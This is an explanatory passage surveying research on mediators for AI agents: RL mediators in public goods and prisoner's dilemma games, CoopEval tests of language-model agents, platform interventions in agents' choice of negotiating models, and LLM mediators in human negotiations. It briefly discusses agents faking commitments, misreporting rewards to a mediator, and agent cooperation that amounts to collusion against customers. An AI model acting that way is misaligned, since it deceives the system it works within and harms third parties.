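In the public goods game, each of N agents has one point and can keep it or contribute it. The game multiplies all contributions by n and divides the result equally among all N agents, including those that kept their point. With N = 3 and n = 2, an agent that contributes gives up 1 point, and every agent receives 2/3 of a point in return. Self-interested agents contribute nothing, although each would end with 2 points instead of 1 if all three contributed.

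A naive mediator contributes for any coalition of two or three agents. If all three commit, each gains 1. But an agent that stays out gains 4/3 from the other two's contributions, so one agent leaves. The remaining two gain only 1/3 each, but they stay because the mediator doesn't contribute for a coalition of one. In equilibrium, two agents commit and the third free-rides.

The mediator can prevent this by contributing less reliably for a coalition of two:

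| Probability of contributing for two members | Gain of each member | Gain of the outsider | Gain of each if all three commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At a probability of 0.75, the third agent no longer gains by staying out. A lower probability would also deter free-riding, but it would make a coalition of two less attractive. Learners need a reason to form small coalitions, since they are unlikely to discover by chance that they all benefit when everyone commits at once.

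The weights lead the mediator to contribute 75% of the time. When a coalition of two contributes one more point, its members together gain 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 and the outsider gains 2/3. Since agents already benefit from joining, λ is close to zero, and the mediator's objective changes by about 1/3 − 2μ/3. The mediator therefore contributes if the outsider's weight μ is below 1/2 and holds back if it is above. μ rises as long as the outsider does better by free-riding, and it stops changing only when the outsider is indifferent between joining and staying out, which happens at the 75% rate.

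In the experiment, the mediator learned to contribute 77.4% of the time when it had two members and 99.6% when it had three, and agents committed 91.6% of the time. Under the learned policy, an agent that stays out gains about 0.04 points if both others commit but loses 0.26 if only one does. It is therefore indifferent between committing and staying out when each of the others commits about 93% of the time, which is close to the observed rate.

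The next table shows the average reward, scaled so that 0 is the reward when nobody contributes and 1 is the reward when everybody does. The multiplier n was 2 with 3 or 10 agents and 5 with 25 agents.

| Agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the naive mediator got close to 2/3, the most possible with one free-rider. In the groups of 10 and 25, each contributed point returns only 0.2 to each agent, so contributing benefits a coalition only if it has at least six members. A coalition of exactly six is an equilibrium, because nobody would gain by joining or leaving, but the learners didn't reach it. They committed to the naive mediator 16% of the time in the group of 10 and 12% in the group of 25.

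With the constrained mediator, the rates were 96% and 93%. If 25 agents each commit independently 93% of the time, all 25 commit in fewer than one game in five. A mediator that contributed only when every agent committed would therefore usually contribute nothing, so it matters that Ivanov and colleagues train theirs to act for incomplete coalitions too.

They didn't compare their mediator with other methods for increasing total reward. They chose games in which the best outcome was already known, so that the tests would show only whether agents had a reason to accept it.

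### Committing for longer

In a game with several rounds, the designer also chooses how long a commitment lasts. Ivanov and colleagues call this length the commitment window, and they tested its effect in a two-round game. The second round is the prisoner's dilemma above. The first is the same except that mutual cooperation gives A −1 and B 4, which is still the highest combined payoff.

If agents commit one round at a time, A has no reason to commit in the first round, because it would lose a point. If a commitment covers both rounds, A gets −1 + 2 = 1 by committing and 0 by defecting throughout. A committed in the first round 1% of the time when commitments lasted one round and 99% of the time when they lasted two. With a longer commitment, joining only has to benefit an agent over the whole period, so the mediator can choose actions that give the agent a loss it will later recover.

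The researchers also ran a public goods game of ten rounds. Each agent starts with one point and can contribute half of what it has in each round. Without a mediator, the reward was below 0.02. Ivanov and colleagues report these rewards with one:

| | Naive, one round | Constrained, one round | Naive, whole game | Constrained, whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 0.145 | 0.478 | 0.963 | 0.986 |
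| 10 agents | 0.0 | 0.729 | 0.788 | 0.787 |

When agents committed for the whole game, the constraints made almost no difference. For three agents, compound growth explains this. If everyone always contributes, each agent's points grow by 50% per round and reach about 58 by the end. An agent that stays out for the whole game while the other two contribute ends up with only about 16, because the others have much less to contribute. Staying out for a single round is more tempting, because if all three start the round with equal points, the points of the agent that stays out grow by 67% instead of 50%.

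### Sharing the gains fairly

Agents have reason to commit if doing so leaves them at least as well off as staying out, but this condition doesn't determine how they divide the gains. Ivanov and colleagues show this with another prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. Agent 2 can also sacrifice its payoff, so that it gets 0 and agent 1 gets 5.

The sacrifice gives the highest total, so the naive mediator usually chose it, and agent 2 learned to refuse to commit. The best constrained mediator would choose the sacrifice half the time and mutual cooperation the other half. Agent 2 would then average 1, the same as from mutual defection, and agent 1 would average 3.5. The trained mediator chose the sacrifice 40% of the time, and both agents committed in over 98% of cases. Compared with mutual defection, agent 1 gained about 2.2 points and agent 2 about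 0.2.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) gives the mediator a different goal, maximizing the return of the worst-off agent. The mediator only chooses who leads in each round and doesn't act for the agents. The leader moves first, and the others respond with whatever gives them the highest immediate reward.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, followers copy the leader. If the leader cooperates, it gets 2 and a follower gets 1. If it defects, it gets 3 and a follower gets −2. Each leader therefore gains a point in its own round by defecting. But when two agents take turns leading over four rounds, each gets a total of 6 if both cooperate as leaders and only 2 if both defect.

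The mediator records what each agent has earned and uses this record to choose the next leader. An agent that treats the others fairly is more likely to lead again. This incentive disappears in the last round, and when it was tested alone, leaders learned to be fair in every round except the last. The full method therefore adds a final stage in which the mediator can transfer rewards between agents.

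In tests with two and four agents, the full method gave the worst-off agent a better result than a fixed leader, alternating leaders or leaders chosen by vote. It reached the best possible result in the game of chicken and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. Voting gave erratic results because selfish agents often couldn't agree on a leader.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also used a game in which the leader chooses which kind of resource the group collects. One kind gives the leader 5 and its follower 1, and another gives both 4. If two agents each lead once, they get 6 each by choosing selfishly and 8 each by choosing fairly. When every agent had an unfair resource that it preferred, only the full method reliably led to fair choices.

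This mediator has less control over what agents do than Ivanov and colleagues' mediator, but agents can't opt out of it. It can also in effect tax them, since the final transfer can be as large as the biggest difference between two agents' last rewards. Another limitation is that the followers are short-sighted, whereas real followers might refuse to go along with an unfair leader, or cooperate now to lead later.

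### Language models that design their own mediator

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to test mediators with language-model agents. It compared mediators with three other ways of supporting cooperation. In one, agents could sign contracts that set payments between them depending on what they do. In another, they played repeatedly with the same partner. In the third, they changed partners each round but could see a record of each new partner's past moves, so every agent had a reputation.

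The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with three players, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who then decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price earns more, so each has an incentive to undercut the other until both charge 2.

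The agents had to design the mediator themselves. Each proposed a rule for what the mediator would do depending on how many agents let it act for them. They voted for every proposal they approved of, and the most popular one took effect. Each agent then decided whether to let the mediator act for it or choose its own actions. Contracts went through a similar process.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in every combination, instructing each to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation with replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more become more common.

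| | Average of all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No support for cooperation | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners of partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory doesn't predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four approaches can make cooperation an equilibrium. For reputation, the strongest form of the proof needs records that include partners of partners. Their proof for mediators uses the same kind of rule as in the prisoner's dilemma above, where the mediator cooperates if everyone commits and otherwise defects for those who did. They note that universal defection also remains an equilibrium.

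The mediator's results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) averaged between 0.85 and 0.87. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.76, Qwen3-30B 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. The two weakest models often failed to commit to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that an action such as committing was its best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Such models become rare in the selection simulation, which explains why mediators then do as well as contracts.

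Free-riding was again the main difficulty. On the same scale, agents scored 0.83 with the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma but only 0.47 in the public goods game, where they scored 0.88 with contracts. The public goods game multiplies contributions by 1.5, so if the mediator always contributes for any two members, the third agent gets 2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. Some models proposed rules that didn't solve such problems. Committing was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of proposed rules in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. The public goods game was also the only one where agents often failed to find a mediator that everyone approved of.

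Contracts produced more cooperation but less equal results. With contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Contracts let agents transfer points to one another, and Claude was sometimes too generous. A mediator can only choose among the game's ordinary actions, so other agents have fewer ways to exploit a generous one.

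These games were small, with payoffs stated in the prompt, and each combination of models played each game only three times, so the averages are more informative than any single match. They suggest that capable models can already design a workable mediator and use it when appropriate, at least if they can see everyone's payoffs.

### Whose interests the mediator serves

Ivanov and colleagues define a mediator as benevolent, but a mediated equilibrium doesn't require the mediator to be benevolent. In the stag hunt from the background section, both agents get 5 if they hunt and 2 if they gather. Suppose a company that profits from gathering runs a mediator that always gathers for anyone who commits. If B commits, A can get at most 2, which it gets by committing too. Mutual commitment is therefore an equilibrium, even though the agents would each get 5 if they both ignored the mediator and hunted.

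The constraints used in training don't rule this out either. They compare an agent's payoff from joining with its payoff from staying out while the mediator still acts for the others, not with its payoff if there were no mediator. A mediator could therefore satisfy them by lowering outsiders' payoffs instead of raising members' payoffs.

The training objective could encourage the mediator to punish outsiders, because it subtracts their weighted rewards. Ivanov and colleagues stress that their mediator doesn't punish outsiders and that members merely cooperate less when the coalition is incomplete. In the public goods game, withholding contributions is the only way to make outsiders worse off. In a game where members could attack outsiders, the same objective might favour attacking them.

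Agents are better protected if they can read the mediator's rule before committing, as in *CoopEval*. They can't easily do this when the rule is a neural network, and they lose more by trusting the wrong mediator when the commitment window is long.

A mediator that serves all its members well can also harm people outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion. In their traveller's dilemma, for example, the "cooperative" outcome is that both sellers charge the highest price, which is worse for their customers than if the sellers defected.

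### Fake commitments

These models assume that an agent can refuse to commit but can't claim to have committed and then act for itself. Without this assumption, the prisoner's dilemma returns. If B commits and A only pretends to, the mediator cooperates for B while A defects, so A gets 7 instead of 2 and B gets −5.

Suppose the mediator sometimes detects a fake commitment in time to defect for B, which leaves A with 0. A still does better on average by faking unless the chance of detection is above 5/7, or about 71%. Ivanov and colleagues avoid the problem by having the mediator carry out the actions itself. This is realistic for a router that controls where data goes, but less so for a trading agent that could open a second account. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggested that cryptography might make commitments binding without central control, and Ivanov and colleagues leave this as an open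 question.

### Access to everyone's rewards

To tell whether an agent would do better inside or outside the coalition, the mediator needs to estimate returns it can't observe directly, such as what a member would have earned by leaving. In Ivanov and colleagues' method, a second network makes these estimates. During training, this network receives the observations and rewards of all agents, including those that didn't commit. After training, the mediator needs only the members' observations.

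This works in a simulation, but agents with different owners may keep their rewards private or misreport them. In the game with the sacrifice, agent 2 gets 1 from mutual defection. If it convinced the mediator that it gets 1.5, the mediator would have to choose mutual cooperation 75% of the time instead of 50% to persuade agent 2 to commit. Agent 2's average payoff would rise from 1 to 1.5, and agent 1's would fall from 3.5 to 2.75. Like the factory that holds out for a higher payment, agent 2 would gain by exaggerating what it gives up. The lie would also lower the agents' total payoff from 4.5 to 4.25, because the mediator would choose the most productive outcome less often.

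## Mediating the choice of bargaining agents

A mediator that acts for agents must work with whatever agents people bring to it, and people choose those agents strategically. Madmon and Tennenholtz argued in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (May 2026) that platforms and regulators should intervene earlier, when a company picks the language model, instructions and tools that will negotiate for it.

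The players in this stage, called the agent-design game, are the people or companies that deploy agents. Each picks an agent without knowing what the others will pick. A player's payoff is what its agent earns on average against the others' agents, minus what the agent costs. The model includes only the average result of the negotiation for each combination of agents, not the negotiation itself.

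### A tool that helps only its owner

In Madmon and Tennenholtz's first example, two companies' agents bargain over a contract. Each company chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and company 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Company 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | 1: expensive | 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 2: expensive, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| 2: cheap, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
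| 2: expensive, tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| 2: cheap, tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other company does, company 1 earns more with the cheap model, and company 2 earns most with the cheap model and the tool. In the only equilibrium, each therefore gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. Both would earn more with expensive models and no tool, although company 1 would gain only 0.01.

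By the formulas behind the table, the tool raises the contract's value from 10 to 10.24 when both models are cheap, but it costs 0.91, so the two companies lose 0.67 overall. Company 2 uses it anyway because it raises company 2's share of the contract from 45% to 53%. Company 2 gains 0.05 and company 1 loses 0.72.

If the platform bans the tool, both companies choose cheap models and the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. Company 1 now gets 4.62, but company 2 gets 3.85, slightly less than before. A payment of 0.10 from company 1 to company 2 would leave both better off than they were with the tool.

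The platform could also charge a fee for the tool. Any fee above 0.05 would make company 2 give up the tool, so nobody would pay the fee. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that a ban is the extreme case, a fee so large that nobody would choose the option. The example is sensitive to the tool's original cost, though. If that had been 0.97, company 2 wouldn't have used the tool and there would have been nothing to fix.

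### Payments that nobody has to make

In the second example, two companies each choose a format for their agents' negotiation. Company 1 has a powerful model and prefers ordinary language. Company 2 has a weaker model, pays more to process text and prefers structured messages. If the companies choose different formats, their agents can't work together.

| | 2: language | 2: structured |
|---|---|---|
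| 1: language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| 1: structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Matching on either format is an equilibrium with a total payoff of 8. In another equilibrium, each company picks its preferred format with probability 7/12, so the formats fail to match 51% of the time and the total payoff averages only 1.83.

Suppose a mediator wants both companies to use language. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Position* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the mediator promises company 1 a bonus of 6 if it chooses language and company 2 chooses the structured format. The bonus raises company 1's payoff in that case from −2 to 4, so language is its best choice whatever company 2 does. Company 2 can work this out, so it chooses language too. Because the formats match, the mediator pays nothing.

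This relies on company 2 to predict what company 1 will do. The later version promises a bonus of 8 to either company if it alone chooses language, which makes language the best choice for each company whatever the other does. The companies can't profit by staging a mismatch to collect the bonus, because their total would be −4 + 8 = 4 instead of 8.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved in 2003 that promises like these can make any pure Nash equilibrium the best choice for everyone at no cost. The players have to believe that the mediator would pay, and the promise stops being free if they make mistakes. If company 2 picks the wrong format once in a hundred games, the bonus costs 0.08 per game on average. The target must also already be an equilibrium. Leaving the tool off isn't one in the contract example, so the platform would have to offer a bonus of more than 0.05 for it and pay that bonus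 every time.

A company that reasons about a promise responds to it immediately, whereas a naive learner steered by bonuses responds only to rewards it has received.

### Recommendations that players want to follow

Matching on language favours company 1, and matching on the structured format favours company 2. A mediator can treat them equally by tossing a coin and recommending language to both or the structured format to both. Each company then gets 4 on average, and the total is still 8.

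The companies have good reason to follow the recommendation. If the mediator recommends language to company 1, company 1 knows that company 2 has received the same recommendation. Company 1 then gets 5 by following and −2 by switching. If the mediator recommends the structured format, company 1 gets 3 by following and −2 by switching.

This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can find the best correlated equilibrium efficiently.

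Recommendations alone can't solve the problem in the contract example. Company 2 earns more with the tool whatever company 1 does, so it would ignore any advice to leave the tool off.

### Choosing what to reveal

A mediator that knows more than the players can also influence them through what it tells them. Information design extends Bayesian persuasion to several receivers, who may each get a different message. Information design has no role in the format game, where both companies already know everything that matters, so Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrate it with another example.

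Several companies each set their agent's temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is. The best setting, θ, depends on users' tastes. Only the platform knows θ, but the companies know that it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A company that chooses the setting a loses ½(a − θ)². The platform wants the average setting to follow users' tastes but also wants the agents to differ from one another.

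The platform's best policy is to recommend kθ plus noise to each company, with the noise cancelling out across companies. Here k = 1/(2ρ) + 1/(2N), where N is the number of companies and ρ is the weight the platform puts on diversity. With two companies and ρ = 1, k is 0.75. If θ is 1, the platform might recommend 1.2 to one company and 0.3 to the other.

The companies follow these recommendations because the platform adds just enough noise (a standard deviation of 0.43) to make each recommendation the company's best estimate of θ. Each company then loses 0.125 on average, compared with 0.5 if it learned nothing.

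The companies would lose nothing if the platform revealed θ. The noise raises the platform's own score from 0.50 to 0.56 at the companies' expense. A mediator that maximized only the companies' total payoff would reveal θ without noise.

### Thirteen models that bargain

Madmon and Tennenholtz tested restrictions and recommendations on an existing set of games played by real models. The games come from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), in which 13 language models negotiated with one another. About 33,700 of these games were alternating-offer bargaining, in which Alice proposes how to split a sum of money. If Bob rejects her offer, he makes one, and they continue in turn.

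Because of discounting, a delayed deal is usually worth less, and if the players never agree, both get nothing. The 384 versions of the game differed in the sum, the discount factors, the number of rounds, what the players knew about each other and whether they could add messages to their offers.

In the standard theory, two fully rational players who know each other's discount factors agree in the first round. If both discount factors are 0.9 and there is no last round, Alice gets 52.6%. Only delay or failure to agree can reduce total welfare in this game, so the choice of models affects it if some pairs agree faster or more reliably than others.

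The best model also depends on the opponent. When Bob used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Alice did best with Mistral Large, which ranked only 11th of the 13 models when Shapira and colleagues averaged over all opponents.

In the agent-design game built from these data, Alice and Bob each choose one model for all versions of the bargaining game. In the only equilibrium, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their payoffs are about 0.047 and 0.026, for a total of 0.073.

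These payoffs are measured relative to the average outcome, so 0.073 is how far the equilibrium pair exceeds the average, and percentage gains on it exaggerate the improvement. For example, if the payoffs are shares of the sum and an average pair of models realises 85% of it, the equilibrium pair would realise about 92%, and an 11% gain on 0.073 would add less than one percentage point.

Some of the models' scores are also barely distinguishable. In the role of Alice, Llama 3.3 70B, both Claude models and GPT-4o had average scores within 0.4 points of one another, and each average had a margin of error of 0.7 points. Small errors could therefore change which pair is the equilibrium. All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old, so the exercise is more useful as a test of the method than as advice on which models to use.

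### Restricting the catalogue

Some platforms supply the models and can limit the choice to one developer. When Madmon and Tennenholtz allowed only Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, Alice chose Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bob chose Gemini 2.0 Flash in the only equilibrium. Total welfare was 11.26% higher than without the restriction.

The gain depends on excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stays in the catalogue, there is a second equilibrium in which both players choose it and total welfare is lower than with no restriction. The better equilibrium still exists, but the players may not reach it, because if each expects the other to use Gemini 1.5 Flash, neither gains by switching to another Gemini model.

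With all 13 models available, this bad outcome isn't an equilibrium, so at least one player must be able to gain by switching to another developer's model. The restriction removes that option. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that the platform could keep the whole Gemini family and promise payments to select the better equilibrium, as in the format game.

A model can affect the outcome even if nobody uses it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) adds a regulator to the GLEE data. The regulator chooses the rules of the game, such as whether the players know each other's discount factors, to make the result as fair or as efficient as possible.

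In one example with four models, the regulator aims for fairness and chooses rules that give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the old rules she would use it and Bob would fall to 0.40, so the regulator switches to the rules that are now fairest. Neither player uses the fifth model under the new rules, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Shapira and colleagues call this a "poisoned apple". This pattern accounted for up to about three in ten of the cases where a new model helped one player and hurt the other.

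Allowing the regulator to ban one model made this more common. In bargaining with a fairness goal, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The option to ban a model gives the regulator more combinations of rules and models to choose from, so a new release is more likely to change the best combination. The best response isn't necessarily to ban the new model. The rate fell again only when the regulator could ban many models.

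### Recommendations with vouchers

Madmon and Tennenholtz's second method leaves all 13 models available. The platform draws a pair of models at random, recommends one to each player and gives out vouchers, such as discounts on computing, if both follow the recommendation. The vouchers let the platform recommend pairs that players would otherwise abandon.

The best scheme uses only five pairs of models, and two of these make up 91% of the recommendations. Total welfare rises to 0.0952, 29.6% above the baseline. The vouchers cost 0.0073 on average, about 10% of baseline welfare, and Alice receives more than 90% of their value.

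The calculation in the paper's appendix shows that the 29.6% leaves the vouchers out completely. It doesn't add them to what the players receive or subtract what the platform spends. Other ways of counting give different results:

| Treatment of the vouchers | Total | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.0952 | 29.6% |
| Platform's cost subtracted | 0.0880 | about 20% |
| Added to the players' payoffs | 0.1025 | about 40% |

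Leaving the vouchers out is reasonable if they only move money from the platform to the players, because the players' gain cancels the platform's cost. Subtracting their cost treats the vouchers as wasted. This is the cautious choice, and the scheme was designed to maximise the total calculated this way. Adding the vouchers counts the players' gain but ignores the platform's cost.

The printed solution also mistakenly assigns Bob's vouchers to two pairs that the platform never recommends, so he would never receive them. Moving them to recommended pairs in which Bob uses the same models corrects the mistake without changing the cost.

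Both methods require the platform to know how every pair of models performs and to measure this again whenever a new model comes out. *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, by Liu, Riemer and colleagues, proposes a mediator that needs less information. It uses reinforcement learning to learn how to steer language-model agents towards better equilibria, based only on the resulting welfare.

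### Do markets need this help?

Competition might make mediation unnecessary, since people who lose out have a reason to change their agents. Intervention can also stifle innovation or provoke unintended responses. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets are better left alone. They call for methods to detect when mediation is justified, for example because one side has much more information, power or computing capacity. They also call for mediators that can explain their decisions.

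This reply leaves the hard part to future research, but the contract example suggests a more specific answer. The companies could fix the bad outcome there with a side deal, though not through better choices of agent, because each company's choice is already the best response to the other's. Company 1 would pay up to 0.72 to get rid of the tool, and company 2 would accept anything above 0.05. They need a platform mainly if company 1 can't check whether company 2 has switched the tool off.

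Mediation can also hurt companies that lose an advantage they held, and outsiders such as the developer of a tool that the platform discourages. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that designers can build fairness into the mediator's goal by requiring that nobody ends up worse off, penalising large individual losses or including the outsiders as players in the game.

The first of these requirements would rule out the ban in their contract example unless company 1 compensated company 2. Including outsiders would matter for the restricted catalogue, because under it every developer except Google loses its customers. A platform that sells Gemini models would benefit from that restriction whether or not the restriction raised welfare.

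The theory also assumes that people choose the agents that serve them best. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite a study of more than 200 people who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they did better when an AI negotiated for them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) attributes the advantage of delegating to the lack of human intervention, since people who received advice modified, overrode or ignored it. A platform that predicts choices from payoffs alone could therefore make the wrong recommendation.

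### Language models as mediators in live negotiations

A mediator can also intervene in the negotiation itself, and language models can now do this in ordinary conversation. Yang and Nyarko tested a mediator that starts work only after two people have made a deal. In their experiment, 344 people worked in pairs to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

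The timing gives people a reason to be open. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the price is undecided, because the seller could ask for more if he knew about it. Once the price is fixed, she can reveal the deadline safely, and the mediator may discover that the seller also wants to finish quickly. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

Participants adopted the new deal 87% of the time. They rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people in the control group, who kept their original deals. Older software that worked out improved deals from preferences stated in advance did much worse. In a 2016 study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it.

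Either person can refuse the new deal, so neither has to accept a loss. This addresses the worry about redistribution better than a ban does. But the control group had no interview and no second chance to agree, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the language model, or how much a human mediator or another round of talks would have achieved.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with human ones. People played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and GPT-4o played the angry buyer. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, untrained people mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. GPT-5 reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped the two sides find deals with a higher joint value when such deals were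 available, but this result was only marginally significant. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue, which real mediators usually have to find out.

Some tests measure agreement instead of welfare. In the harder negotiations simulated for *ProMediate* (2025), a mediator designed to be socially skilled increased consensus by 10.65%, while a generic one increased it by 7.01%. As in group discussions, more consensus doesn't necessarily mean a better outcome.

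*PolicyMediator* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to mediate between governments and businesses. Six Chinese regions offer support such as cash, office space and computing to one-person companies, which choose where to settle. A company may turn down a suitable region because it doesn't know about the support or doubts that it will arrive. The mediator explains the policies to companies, using only verified facts, and reports the companies' unresolved concerns to the governments, which then adjust their policies.

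Language models played the companies in a simulation. Li and colleagues measured the companies' average utility and a government score that combined economic performance, employment and equal access to support. They calculated utility from the support that companies actually received, so the mediator couldn't raise it just by making companies more optimistic.

| Comparison | Government score | Company utility |
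|---|---|---|
| Average of eight baselines | +42.4% | +40.9% |
| Strongest baseline | +6.3% | +15.3% |

The strongest baseline adjusted policies by reinforcement learning and gave companies a generic explanation of them. The mediator's average gain over all eight baselines is larger than its gain over this baseline because one of the eight offered no support. Excluding the no-support baseline lowers the average gain in the government score from 42.4% to about 28%.

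Most of the benefit seems to depend on the mediator communicating with both companies and governments. The government score averaged 9.97 with the full system and 7.78 without the mediator. The average was 7.66 when the mediator talked to companies but gave the governments no feedback, so explaining policies to companies was not enough by itself.

Li and colleagues treat the six regional governments as a single leader with a shared goal, and acknowledge that the results may not apply to regions that compete. Real regions may try to attract companies from one another, and each would then have a reason to choose a mediator that favoured its own offers.
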